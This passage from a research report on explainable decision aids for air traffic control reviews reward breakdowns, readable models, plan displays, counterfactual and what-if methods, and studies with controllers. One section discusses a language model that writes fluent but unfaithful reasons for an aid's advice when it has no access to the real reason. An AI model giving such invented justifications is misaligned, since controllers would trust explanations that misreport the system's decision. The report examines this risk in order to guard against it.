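| Number of instructions | −2 | −4 | +2 |
| Total | −10 | −19 | +9 |

The controller would see the last column as a bar chart. Turning B costs more delay, but it is safer and needs fewer instructions.

With ten or more parts, such a chart would be hard to read. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore calculate a "minimal sufficient explanation". The program adds up everything that counts against the chosen action, which here is 3 points of delay. It then adds up the advantages, largest first, until they exceed that total. Safety is enough by itself, so the short explanation is that the gain in safety outweighs the extra delay. It leaves out the number of instructions because the choice would have been the same without it.

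The parts can be misleading if the system learns them in the wrong way. One earlier method, HRA, trains each part as though it alone would control every later decision. In an air traffic aid, the delay value would then be calculated as if every later choice would save time, and the safety value as if every later choice would favour safety, although no single plan could do both. Juozapaitis and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a small grid game, where an agent directly below a treasure kept walking into a wall. Reaching the treasure ended the game, but the value for gold was calculated as if the agent could still collect gold elsewhere and then come back for the treasure, so moving up to it seemed like a loss. Their method updates every part using the action that is best overall, and they prove that the parts converge to the correct values in the simplest setting, where a table stores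 each value.

Another method learns values that include the random moves a system makes while exploring during training. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, came across its effects in an experiment where 124 people with no background in AI watched an agent play a simple strategy game. Some saw bars for the different types of reward, some saw saliency maps, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. The agent had sometimes attacked its own side at random during training, and its values still included penalties for doing so, although it had stopped. Eight participants noticed these unreasonable penalties, and all eight had seen the reward bars. An engineer would want to catch such a fault before a decision aid went into service.

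Only the group that saw both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than the control group did. But at three of the 14 decision points, that group was the worst at predicting the agent's next move, and the control group was the best. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined, even though everyone had at least eight minutes for each decision, nearly as long as the controller has for the whole conflict between A and B.

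The participants weren't controllers, and a game is very different from a control room. But no matter who reads them, the bars don't connect a reward to the facts that produced it. In a video game example from *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the reward part for a gopher favoured moving left over moving left and firing by 0.396, while the part for the ground favoured the opposite by 0.047. The gopher clearly mattered more, but the numbers don't show what about the gopher mattered. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) argues that rewards alone are usually an incomplete explanation, and adds the variables that trigger them. For B, "safety +10" would be much more useful with the 2.83-mile gap beside it.

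An aid can offer this kind of comparison without reinforcement learning. *Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that resolves conflicts by repeatedly altering and recombining sets of flight paths. It evaluates each set by how long any conflict lasts, how long the flight paths are, and how many orders the controller must give. These measures are close to the three parts in the table, but they are in units a controller already uses, such as seconds and miles. The 10 points for safety, by contrast, depend on weights the designers chose, and a controller can't compare those points with anything on the screen.

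### Building a model that people can read

All the methods so far add an explanation to a system that nobody can read directly. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that this is the wrong approach for serious decisions, and that engineers should instead use models people can read, such as short lists of rules or formulas with few terms.

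Rudin argues, in part, that a separate explanation has to be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original model everywhere, nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user can't tell which. Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove that the two use the same information. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and said the program depended on race. Rudin replies that the program might use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data.

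She also points out that decision-makers often have information that the model lacks. COMPAS leaves out how serious the current crime is, and some judges may not realise this. Similarly, a controller who has just heard that B is carrying a sick passenger may not know whether the aid has taken this into account. If the aid used a readable rule, the controller or an instructor could check.

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate on data whose columns already have a clear meaning, such as speed or age. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. The team improved accuracy much more by reading the models' results, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. Their most accurate models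 were simple, with few terms.

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues reach the same conclusion for railways. They think that using a model that is readable by design is, for now, the only safe way to guarantee a trustworthy explanation, and note that regulated applications already use such models. One of their examples is a 1991 rule-based system for interlocking, the equipment that stops signallers from setting conflicting routes.

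Mehmeti and colleagues disagree. They accept the usual objection to simple models and add that such models may miss critical aspects of air traffic control. Their experiment can't support this claim, because it didn't include a simple model for comparison. The problem they used also has a readable solution. The shortest way around a circular zone is to fly straight until the path just touches the circle, follow the edge, and leave in a straight line for the target.

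A better objection is that Rudin's examples come from a different kind of task. Most concern a single prediction about one person or one piece of equipment. An air traffic aid has to choose a series of actions for many aircraft, and each action changes the options for the other aircraft. Rudin says she has never met a high-stakes problem that required a black box, but the fields she lists are health care, criminal justice, energy reliability and finance, so her experience doesn't settle whether a busy air traffic sector requires one.

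Procter and colleagues report that the controllers who watched the two Bluebird agents generally found Hawk, with its simple rules, easier to follow. But at one point, Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft that the controllers would have sent back to its own route. They could see exactly what it was doing and were baffled by it. Hawk decides only its next instruction, so it has no longer-term plan to display. An action by a rule-based system can be explained by the rule behind it, but when the system fails to act because nobody wrote the necessary rule, there may be nothing to point to.

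A program can be hard for its users to follow even when its developers can read it. Falcon is an optimiser, not a trained network, and it searches for the best set of plans for several aircraft at once. Engineers can read its goals and code, but the controllers found it a lot to interpret, probably because the plan for one aircraft depends on the plans for the others.

Seeing more of an agent's behaviour didn't necessarily increase the controllers' trust in it. One described growing more negative about the agent as it repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. That is a good result for transparency, because the controller had noticed a real weakness. Rudin's argument is about whether people can understand a model, and a poor model can be easy to understand.

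Her case seems very strong for a single pair of aircraft in still air, because the formula for the closest approach of A and B is already a complete and readable model. A learned network would only add doubt. In crowded traffic, a reasonable compromise might be to have an opaque program search for a plan and a readable one check it. The controller would then get a reliable account of why the plan keeps aircraft apart, but not of why the program chose it over other safe plans.

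### Putting the reasons into sentences

Bars, branches and formulas take some training to read. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can turn the same information into ordinary sentences. It takes in a record from the aid and produces text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word.

How good the explanation is depends on what the aid logs. Suppose it logs that it advised a turn for B, that the predicted gap to A was 2.83 miles, and that it rejected a turn for A because of a third aircraft. A language model could write, "Turn B, because it will pass 2.83 miles from A, and other traffic prevents A from turning." If the log is correct, so is the sentence, and a controller can read it in a few seconds.

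But if the aid is a network that records only its inputs and the turn it chose, the language model has no access to the network's actual reason. It could still produce an equally fluent sentence, using the sort of reason that people usually give for a turn. This is the plausible but unfaithful explanation described earlier, in a form that is particularly easy to believe. Also giving the language model attributions would help only a little, because it might turn "heading 0.45" into "B's heading is the main cause of the conflict", a causal claim that the number doesn't support.

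Engineers can reduce the risk by having the aid record its reasons in a fixed format and using a second program to compare the text with the record. That program can easily check callsigns and distances, but checking the word "because" is much harder, as it would need to confirm that the aid acted for the reason in the sentence. The controller wouldn't have time to check the log. For short advisories, a fixed template with blanks for the callsigns, the distance and the logged reason may be better. Its sentences would all sound alike, but it couldn't add a reason that the aid never recorded.

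## How can it show what it will do and what would happen otherwise?

Once the aid has advised a turn for B, the controller may want to know what the aid will do next, whether it would still advise the turn if something were different, and what would happen to the aircraft if B slowed down instead. The first two questions require predictions about the aid, and the third requires a prediction about the traffic. Each needs its own method: displaying the aid's plan for the first, searching for an input change that alters its output for the second, and running a simulator for the third.

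### Displaying the plan

A plan display shows the aid's planned instructions and the flight paths that should result. If the aid stores a plan, the software only has to draw it. Falcon stores a plan for every aircraft, made up of a series of waypoints and flight levels. According to Carvell and colleagues, its optimiser adjusts the waypoints and levels, looking for the most efficient set that keeps aircraft apart and gets each one to its agreed exit. The screen shows the plans as magenta lines, with points marking the planned instructions.

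Hawk decides only its next instruction, so it has no plan to display. The same is true of a learned network that picks one turn at a time, like the one that steers around the no-fly zone. Engineers can still forecast the network's actions by running it in a simulator, which moves the aircraft after each turn so that the network can pick the next. But the network won't necessarily make the same turns outside the simulator. If the wind is stronger than in the simulator, the aircraft will be in a different position five minutes later and the network may choose a different turn.

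Delays can also upset a stored plan. Kent and colleagues attach each instruction in Mallard's plans to a condition instead of a time. For example, an aircraft might turn back once it is more than 5 miles to the side of the other aircraft. A display for such an aid should probably show the condition as well as the expected time, or a controller could mistake a late instruction for a change of plan.

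Kent and colleagues propose two displays for Mallard. The detailed one is for training and review, and has a timeline that controllers can drag to see how each conflict led to a strategy and then to a changed plan. The display for live work shows only the proposed flight paths, the points where instructions are due, the instructions ready to issue, and any conflict alerts. Controllers could still call up the reasons. The developers have built prototypes of both displays but have not yet measured how well they work for controllers.

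### What controllers could tell from the displays

In the sessions with Hawk and Falcon, Procter and colleagues showed controllers the agent's plan and the relevant aircraft, meaning those that limit what a selected aircraft can safely and efficiently do. They chose these two kinds of information after discussions with controllers. A scrolling list also showed the instructions each agent had issued.

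The two agents identify relevant aircraft differently. Hawk marks any aircraft that might come too close to the selected one. Falcon starts with the most efficient plan for an aircraft entering the sector and finds the traffic that affects it. Then it finds the traffic that affects those aircraft and plans for the whole group together. If B were entering, Falcon might mark A because it crosses B's path, and then a third aircraft, C, because it limits where A can go. C would then be on the controller's screen even if it never came near B.

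The controllers thought aloud while watching both agents handle simulated traffic. The markings helped them see from the 12-knot overtaking case that Hawk was too cautious about one aircraft catching up with another. A developer could respond by changing how Hawk treats small differences in speed. The controllers could also use the list of past instructions to judge whether Hawk was behaving as if it had a plan, even though it had none. But neither the markings nor the list explained Hawk's unnecessary headings, which had baffled the controllers.

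Falcon's fuller display took more effort to read than Hawk's, which one controller said immediately showed what was relevant. Falcon's turn for B might make sense only if C also climbs, so a controller may have to work through several other magenta lines to judge one.

The study can't show whether the longer plans were the problem, because the agents differed in how they controlled traffic as well as in what they displayed. Testing Falcon with and without its plans on the screen would separate the two. The controllers also only watched, so the sessions don't show whether the displays would help someone who had to accept or reject advice while managing traffic. Procter and colleagues call the findings preliminary and don't report how many controllers took part or how often they understood an agent correctly. The study is good evidence that such displays can expose particular faults, but it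 can't show how often they would.

### A plan that works in only one future

The controllers often thought that the agents fell short of good practice. Instructors at the NATS training college also found shortcomings when Carvell and colleagues had them formally assess the agents on a version of the course for new controllers. In January 2025, each agent ran three half-hour exercises. Falcon was satisfactory in only one of the four areas assessed, coordination, which means handing aircraft to the next sector as agreed. Hawk was unsatisfactory in all four. Hawk's developers then changed it to detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance, and in August 2025 it was satisfactory in everything except safety.

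To check whether such grades are reliable, the researchers had at least seven instructors score each of 19 runs, some by agents and some by human trainees. The instructors' rankings had an average correlation of 0.59, so they agreed fairly well but far from perfectly. They agreed with each other as much about the agents as about the trainees.

Both agents failed on safety, although the assessors' comments mention no loss of separation by either agent. Trainees have to give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if the wind changes or a pilot responds late. An assessor counted six cases where Hawk hadn't ensured this, and one unsafe instruction.

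That standard is hard for plan displays to meet. A single line for each aircraft shows one future, usually the one the aid rates most likely. The lines for A and B could stay 6 miles apart on the screen even though a 30-second delay by one pilot would bring the aircraft too close. A controller can't see that from the lines, and would need to know how changes in conditions would affect the plan.

### Finding the smallest change that alters the advice

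*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* suggests using counterfactual explanations for the Bluebird agents, because the method might work for any agent, however it makes decisions. In its example, an agent turns one aircraft to avoid another, but would not have turned it if the other had been 1,000 feet higher.

A counterfactual search looks for the smallest change to the input that alters the output. If x is the current input and f(x) is the aid's advice, the search is for a new input x′ that solves

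minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

where d measures the size of the change. A simple choice is

d(x, x′) = Σ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / sᵢ

where sᵢ is how much of a change in input i counts as one unit. Without some such scale, the program couldn't compare a change of 20 knots with one of 1,000 feet.

The simplest program tries many altered inputs, runs the aid on each, and keeps the closest one that changes the advice. If the aid produces a continuous score, such as a conflict risk, the program can work faster by following the slope of the score. It then minimises

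λ · (f(x′) − target)² + d(x, x′)

where f is now the score and the target is, for example, a risk just below the level that triggers an advisory. The program raises λ until the score gets close enough to the target. This can miss the smallest change if the score has several dips.

Suppose the aid advises a turn whenever it predicts that two aircraft will pass within 5 miles and 1,000 feet of each other. Changing one thing about B at a time, the advisory would disappear if B were 1,000 feet higher, 17.7 knots slower, or 3.07 miles further back. Which of these is smallest depends on the scale:

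| Change to B | Size if one unit is 1,000 feet, 20 knots or 5 miles | Size if one unit is 2,000 feet, 20 knots or 2 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 feet higher | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 17.7 knots slower | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 3.07 miles further back | 0.61 | 1.54 |

With the first scale, the controller would read that the aid would not have advised a turn if B had been 3 miles further back. With the second, the explanation would be about altitude. Both explanations are true of the same aid and traffic, and the designers' choice of units determines which one the controller sees.

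The controller also can't move B back 3 miles. If the answer is meant to suggest an action, designers can limit the search to speed and altitude. But an engineer looking for faults should search every input. If changing the airline code in B's callsign were enough to cancel the turn, the aid would have learned something it shouldn't have, and a search limited to speed and altitude would miss it.

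Running the aid again on the altered input confirms that the advice changes. It is much harder to prove that no smaller alteration would have done the same, because that means ruling out every input closer to the original.

### Asking why it won't do something

In a counterfactual search, the program selects which change to report, but an operator often wants to know why the aid won't take a particular alternative. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a design for robots that could answer such questions. Its example is a wheeled rover that patrols a nuclear waste store, measuring radiation at set points while keeping its distance from the storage drums.

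A program called a belief-desire-intention agent makes the rover's main decisions. Its beliefs are statements about the world, such as "there is an obstacle ahead". Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is pursuing now. People write its possible plans in advance, and the agent uses logical rules to choose among them. Machine learning handles only narrower jobs, such as recognising objects in camera images. All the rover's information passes through the agent and a second program, the Explainer, so that there is a record for answering questions.

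To explain a past action, the Explainer looks up that record. If the rover went to point C instead of point B, the record would contain the sensor reading, the belief that something was blocking the way to B, and the rule against collisions.

Explaining why an agent won't do something in the future takes more work, because nothing has happened yet. An inspector might ask why the rover can't go to point X. The Explainer has the agent process the instruction "go to point X" without moving the rover. The plan fails because X is closer to a drum than the rules allow, and the Explainer reports this reason. Safety staff could test other rules the same way before anyone connects the agent to a real robot.

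A similar aid for air traffic could answer "Why can't B climb now?" by testing the climb against its rules and reporting the one that blocked it. The answer should be faithful, since it comes from the same rules that would block a real climb. But it would describe only what the aid would do and wouldn't show that the climb was dangerous. If the aid had an outdated position for A, it might refuse a safe climb and still give a clear reason.

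Luckcuck and colleagues had not built the system when they described it, and building it would require changing the agent so that the Explainer could start a dry run. The design also depends on explicit rules and plans. A trained network could be run on an imagined situation too, but it would output only a different action and would not identify a broken rule.

### Running the alternative through a simulator

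An aid can find out what would happen to the aircraft by copying the current traffic into a simulator, changing one action, and running it forward. For A and B in still air, the formula for the closest approach can replace the simulator. Slowing B by 20 knots changes its speed in the formula from 8 miles a minute to 7.67. If the change comes after five minutes, the starting distances become 40 miles for A and 44 for B.

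| What B does | Closest approach to A |
|---|---|
| Keeps its speed | 2.83 miles |
| Slows by 10 knots now | 4.05 miles |
| Slows by 20 knots now | 5.29 miles |
| Slows by 20 knots after five minutes | 4.09 miles |

Slowing B by 20 knots would solve the problem if it slowed now, but not if it waited five minutes. At the lower speed, B drops back by an extra third of a mile each minute, so a later start leaves less time for the gap to grow. Each minute of delay reduces the separation by 0.24 miles, and slowing now leaves a margin of only 0.29 miles over the required 5. The answer "slow B by 20 knots and it will pass safely" is therefore correct for only about 73 seconds. If the controller takes 40 seconds to decide and 20 to give the instruction, and the pilot takes another 20 to respond, the total of 80 seconds is too long. After five minutes, B would have to slow by about 34 knots to achieve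 the same result.

A what-if answer needs an expiry time, which is the Last Time To Decide for that action. The aid could instead keep recalculating the answer, since British radar data arrive every six seconds according to *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*. But a controller may find a countdown easier to use than a distance that keeps changing.

The formula covers only two aircraft, while a simulation of the whole sector, like Mallard's, can show that slowing B would bring it into conflict with an aircraft behind. Mallard is also designed to test each plan with different winds, late pilot responses, and a loss of radio contact in which every aircraft carries on for 15 minutes without new instructions. Kent and colleagues call the flight paths in the radio failure case "counterfactual trajectories", meaning what the aircraft would do. Counterfactual search uses the word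 differently, to refer to changes that would alter the aid's advice.

These answers are only as accurate as the simulator. Carvell and colleagues compared the Bluebird simulator with the training college's simulator by replaying instructions that trainees had given. In the three exercises used to assess the agents, the average horizontal difference was between 0.17 and 0.26 miles. At least 92% of aircraft in each exercise stayed within 2.5 miles and 500 feet of the college's version. That is close enough to recreate a training exercise, but the comparison was between two simulators, and real aircraft vary more.

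Project Bluebird also plans a 2026 experiment that would give an agent the positions and flight paths of real aircraft in real time, according to the magazine Aerospace America. The experiment could compare the agent's forecasts with what the aircraft did, but it would be less informative about alternatives that nobody carried out.

### Forecasts that make wrong advice more convincing

An earlier experiment suggests that a forecast could make bad advice harder for an operator to spot, even though it should make it easier. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) asked 121 people recruited online, with no lending experience required, to decide whether to grant loans. Everyone saw six facts about each loan and an AI system's recommendation. One group saw nothing more, another also saw how important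 each fact was to the model in general, and a third also saw the predicted profit or loss from lending and from refusing.

Each person made 12 decisions, and the AI was wrong in four of them. People followed the wrong advice 62.0% of the time with no explanation, 62.5% with the importance scores, and 70.9% with predicted outcomes. The increase seemed to come mostly from cases where the predicted outcome was a loss. People may have followed the AI in those cases to avoid losing money, as the researchers had expected.

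With so few participants, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). The three groups were also about equally accurate overall (65.5% to 66.9%), because people who saw predicted outcomes also followed more of the correct advice. Accepting every recommendation would have scored 66.7%, so human judgement added almost nothing in any group. The participants weren't trained operators, and a loan decision has little in common with a conflict between aircraft, so controllers may react differently. The result is still a reason to test forecasts with controllers before relying on the forecasts.

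The experiment also used one model for both the recommendation and the forecast. The model recommended whichever option it predicted would pay better, so the forecast could never contradict the advice. When the model overestimated a borrower, it recommended the loan and also predicted a profit, and the second error looked like support for the first. A control room aid would have the same problem if it advised slowing B and then used the same faulty speed for B to predict a safe gap. Designers could instead use a separate simulator with its own data, whose forecast could at least contradict the advice.

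### Showing how wrong a forecast could be

The table gives a closest approach of 5.29 miles if B slows by 20 knots now, but that assumes B settles at exactly 460 knots. At 463 knots, the closest approach is 4.92 miles, and for speeds from 455 to 465 knots, it ranges from 5.93 miles down to 4.67. Showing the controller this range, instead of only "5.29 miles", would make it clear that the instruction might not be enough.

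An aid can estimate the range of paths an aircraft might take by running the simulator many times with slightly different conditions. Controllers usually don't know an aircraft's weight, its performance settings or how quickly its pilot will respond. The industry's standard model leaves out this variation and gives one path for each type of aircraft descending from a given level. The Bluebird simulator can draw values for drag and airspeed from the variation seen in past flights and produce a spread of paths.

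An aid's ranges must be calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the real results should fall inside its 95% ranges. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* sets this as a test for the simulator and also limits how wide the ranges may be. Without that limit, an aid could pass by predicting that A and B will be between 0 and 50 miles apart, which is certainly true but too wide a range to be useful.

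For descending Boeing 737-800s, the framework's simulated distribution of times to the bottom of the descent differed from the real one by about 32 seconds, the average amount that times in one would have to shift to match the other. This figure compares large groups of flights, so it doesn't show how far off the forecast for a single aircraft might be.

The forecast should also state its assumptions. The figure of 5.29 miles assumes that A keeps its speed, B slows immediately, and neither aircraft gets another instruction. A controller who is about to give A a shortcut needs to know that the figure will no longer apply. The range would not account for the shortcut, since it covers only the kinds of variation that the simulator's designers put in.

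Good average calibration can hide failures in the cases that matter most. Suppose an aid makes 1,000 forecasts, 900 for aircraft in steady cruise and 100 for aircraft descending through changing winds. If its 95% ranges are right for 891 of the cruising aircraft and 59 of the descending ones, they are right 95% of the time overall. But a controller relying on the aid for descending aircraft would get a wrong range about two times in five. The framework therefore calls for separate checks on each manoeuvre and aircraft type.

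## How can it recommend an action and justify it?

An advisory spares the controller from thinking of each option. But to judge the advisory, the controller needs to know which other actions the aid compared and how it chose among them.

### Computing an advisory

Das, Kim and Chernova set out the standard definition of a planning problem in *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems* (Das, Kim and Chernova, 2022). Every action has a cost, conditions that must hold before anyone can take it, and effects on the situation. A plan π is a series of actions that leads from the present situation to the goal, and its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions:

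C(π) = Σ c(a), for every action a in π

A plan that misses the goal has infinite cost, and the planner looks for the cheapest plan.

In the example of A and B, the goal is to keep every pair of aircraft separated. Suppose other traffic occupies the levels just above and below B, and a third aircraft prevents A from turning. The planner could still slow B by 20 knots, which gives the 5.29 miles of separation in the earlier what-if comparison. At 460 knots, B takes 27.4 seconds longer to reach the crossing.

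The planner could also send B on a detour. B turns 20 degrees towards the side A is coming from, then turns back and rejoins its route 60 miles further along. The two slanting legs total 60 / cos 20° = 63.85 miles, so the detour adds 3.85 miles, or 28.9 seconds at 480 knots. B now has 87.85 miles to fly to the crossing, and the closest approach becomes (87.85 − 80) × 8 / √128 = 5.55 miles.

| Action for B | Closest approach to A | Delay at the crossing | Extra distance | Latest start |
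|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow by 20 knots | 5.29 miles | 27 seconds | None | 73 seconds from now |
| Detour of 20 degrees | 5.55 miles | 29 seconds | 3.85 miles | About 2.5 minutes from now |

The detour can wait longer because it adds the same distance whenever it starts. It takes 8 minutes, and B only has to be back on its route by the time the aircraft are closest, after about 10.5 minutes.

Both actions keep the aircraft far enough apart, so the choice depends on cost. If the aid counts only delay, it will slow B, which saves 1.5 seconds. But the designers may also want to reward extra separation:

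cost = delay in seconds − w × closest approach in miles

Here w is the number of seconds of delay that an extra mile of separation is worth. Compared with the speed change, the detour adds 0.26 miles of separation and 1.5 seconds of delay, so it scores better once w is above about 6. If the aid also adds a 5-second penalty for each instruction, and the detour needs one more instruction than the speed change, w has to be above about 25.

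No measurement can show which weight is right. A controller on a busy radio frequency may want to save an instruction, while one who expects changeable winds may prefer the extra quarter of a mile. The designers set the weights long before either situation arose, and the controller sees only the recommendation, "slow B by 20 knots".

### What the justification should contain

A useful justification identifies the binding constraints, which are the limits that would change the advice if removed. The 5-mile minimum is binding because it determines how much B has to slow down. The traffic above B is also binding, because without it B could climb 1,000 feet with hardly any delay. The controller may know that the aircraft above is about to leave, in which case the climb is the better choice.

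The justification should also separate actions the aid rejected as unsafe from those it rejected only because they cost more. Climbing B now would cause another conflict, but the detour is safe and costs almost the same as slowing down. If the screen lists both simply as "rejected", the controller can't tell which one is a reasonable substitute.

Finally, the controller needs to know the deadline for acting. A message such as "Slow B by 20 knots within 73 seconds to pass 5.3 miles behind A; level above occupied; turning B also works" fits on a line or two. It leaves out the weights, but a controller with different priorities can see that turning B is also safe.

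### An order without reasons

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is an extreme case because it gives pilots orders without reasons. This onboard device warns them about nearby traffic and, if a collision threatens, orders them to climb or descend. It follows fixed rules and works independently of the controller on the ground.

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. They had been flying at 36,000 feet on tracks that crossed at right angles, much like A and B. The German accident investigators (BFU) used the flight recorders to reconstruct the last minute in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

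Both crews heard a traffic warning 50 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, the controller in Zurich told the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly because of crossing traffic. As he finished, with 36 seconds left, TCAS ordered the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend, but the Tupolev's pilot was already pushing the nose down.

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the TCAS order to climb, but the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction and said the other aircraft was ahead to the right, although the copilot placed it on the left. The Boeing's crew followed their TCAS order to descend, so both aircraft kept descending. Eight seconds before the collision, the Tupolev's TCAS issued an order to climb faster, and the copilot pointed that out too.

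The Tupolev's crew had two contradictory orders, and only the controller's came with a reason. They didn't know the most important fact, that the Boeing had been ordered to descend. The instruction "Climb, other aircraft descending" would have included it. Nobody can know whether that would have changed the captain's mind. A longer explanation would probably have been useless in the 36 seconds available.

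The investigators found that the controller had noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew had kept descending against the TCAS order. They also found underlying problems. The air navigation company had for years tolerated a single controller working at night while the other rested, and the rules on TCAS from international and national authorities, the manufacturer and the airlines were incomplete and partly contradictory. The investigators did not attribute the accident to missing explanations. When there is no time to justify an order, pilots need to know beforehand whether it overrides the controller's instructions. Leaving out the reasons is harder to justify when a decision aid gives a controller several minutes.

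### Advice that matches the controller's own habits

An aid could also avoid disagreements by learning how each controller likes to solve conflicts. Researchers use the term "conformance" for the match between an aid's solution and the controller's own. In an earlier study, sixteen controllers received some advisories that were disguised replays of their own past solutions. They accepted these more often, and responded to them faster, than other advice.

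The European project MAHALO tested whether an aid should match its user, explain itself, or do both. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues describe the project's two simulations, which involved a total of 34 controllers. They excluded two controllers because of faulty data and analysed the results of 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden.

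Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. The researchers then prepared three kinds of advisory:

- **Group-average:** A neural network learned from the solutions of the whole group and chose among sixteen ranges of heading change.
- **Personalised:** The researchers had too little data to train a network for each controller. They instead built each personal model from patterns in that controller's solutions, with only six examples of each conflict.
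- **Optimised:** A program ignored the controllers' solutions. It treated other aircraft as repelling charges and the destination as an attracting one, and learned how much separation to aim for and how early to act. It tried to avoid losses of separation and keep flights close to their planned paths.

Four to six weeks later, the same controllers supervised an automated agent that handled routine traffic and proposed a turn for each conflict. At the lowest level of transparency, they saw only a line showing the new heading. The middle level added a diagram with red zones for headings and speeds that would cause a conflict. The highest level added a text explanation that included the target separation.

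Every controller saw all nine combinations in two conflicts, one with tracks meeting at 68 degrees and the other at 134 degrees. They could accept the turn, adjust it, reverse its direction or change the aircraft's level. Controllers in Sweden could also reject the advice and move the other aircraft.

| Simulation and conflict | Advice with higher agreement ratings | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
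| Italy, 68 degrees | Optimised, over personalised and group-average | Accepted optimised advice as given, adjusted the rest slightly |
| Italy, 134 degrees | No overall difference | No significant difference |
| Sweden, 68 degrees | Personalised and optimised, over group-average | Accepted personalised advice as given, often adjusted the rest |
| Sweden, 134 degrees | Personalised and group-average, over optimised | Accepted both as given, often adjusted optimised advice |

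The size of controllers' changes to the advised separation followed a similar pattern. In the Italian 68-degree conflict, they changed it by an average of 0.54 miles for optimised advice and 1.62 miles for personalised advice. In the Swedish version, the averages were 2.02 miles for optimised advice and 0.70 miles for personalised advice, but this difference was not statistically significant. Controllers there also responded faster to personalised advice than to group-average advice. Workload ratings differed only in the Italian 134-degree conflict, where they rose as the advice moved further from the controller's own habits.

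Transparency had no significant overall effect on any measure, and the controllers tended to respond less favourably when they saw more information. In the Italian 134-degree conflict, greater transparency raised agreement with group-average advice but lowered agreement with the other two kinds of advice.

Westin and colleagues think the separation target explains much of this. The optimised advice aimed for 6.6 or 7.7 miles in Italy, depending on the conflict, and for more than 10 miles in Sweden. Controllers who usually left a separation close to the target generally responded better to the advice. In one Italian comparison at the highest transparency, the typical controller near the target left the advised separation unchanged, while the typical controller further away changed it by 2.57 miles. The text probably made it easier for controllers to see that they disagreed with the advice.

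That explanation is plausible, but these groups had only seven or nine people each, the researchers made many comparisons, and one result was in the opposite direction. The results also don't fully support their conclusion that personalisation makes advice more acceptable, since Italian controllers preferred the optimised advice in the 68-degree conflict. That may be because the personal models were weak. The trials didn't test whether controllers would notice unsafe advice, so they can't show whether matching controllers' habits would make them less watchful.

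The project's official summary, CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, raises another concern, that an aid could push controllers towards one way of working. The advisories always moved a single aircraft, but some controllers preferred to turn both slightly. An aid could also add work, because a controller who already has a solution must read the advice and compare the two.

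Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management*, recommend giving advice before the controller has decided what to do. They would save fuller explanations for cases where the aid's solution differs from the controller's usual one. When time is short, they think showing the separation target may be enough explanation. That makes sense given the MAHALO results, where controllers disagreed most often about the target.

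### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, doubts that an aid should begin with a recommendation, because people fixate on a single answer. Some then accept it when it is wrong, while others distrust the machine and reject it when it is right. Adding an explanation may not help, because it only supports the answer already given. For example, an aid that explains why it recommends slowing B instead of turning it will give reasons against the turn but none in favour of it.

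Miller also argues that recommendations don't fit the way experts think. Experts use intuition to reach a few likely options, then look for evidence for and against each. In a study he cites, trainee anaesthetists who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did little better. The best trainees settled on an idea early and then looked for evidence against it.

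He therefore proposes "evaluative AI", in which the person chooses the options and the machine provides evidence about them. If the controller suggests the detour, the aid might show that the detour gives 5.55 miles and can wait two and a half minutes, but adds 3.85 miles and an extra instruction. It would do the same for the speed change and leave the controller to decide.

Miller acknowledges that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing evidence takes more mental effort. He recommends the approach for important, infrequent decisions that leave time to explore. That excludes much of a controller's work in busy traffic, but the approach might suit a grid operator planning for the evening peak. GridOptions, the power grid tool described earlier, already comes close to Miller's approach.

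The first controlled test was encouraging. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked 302 people online to judge whether houses had a low, medium or high price. Their program calculated how strongly each feature of a house supported each price band:

weight of evidence = log [ P(feature | band) / P(feature | other bands) ]

If 60% of expensive houses and 20% of other houses were well built, the ratio would be 3. The logarithm of 3 is positive, so good construction would be evidence for a high price. A negative logarithm would make it evidence against a high price.

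One group saw the program's answer with its supporting evidence, while another saw the evidence for all three bands and no answer. People who saw all the evidence made better probability estimates in about the same time. They agreed with the program's wrong answers 53% of the time, compared with 74% for those who saw a recommendation. But they also disagreed with its correct answers more often (24% compared with 18%).

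The program was wrong about half of the houses, which favours any design that makes people rely on it less. If those percentages stayed the same with a more accurate program, recommendations would lead to fewer reliance errors once the program was right more than about three-quarters of the time. But the percentages would probably change as people noticed that the program was reliable.

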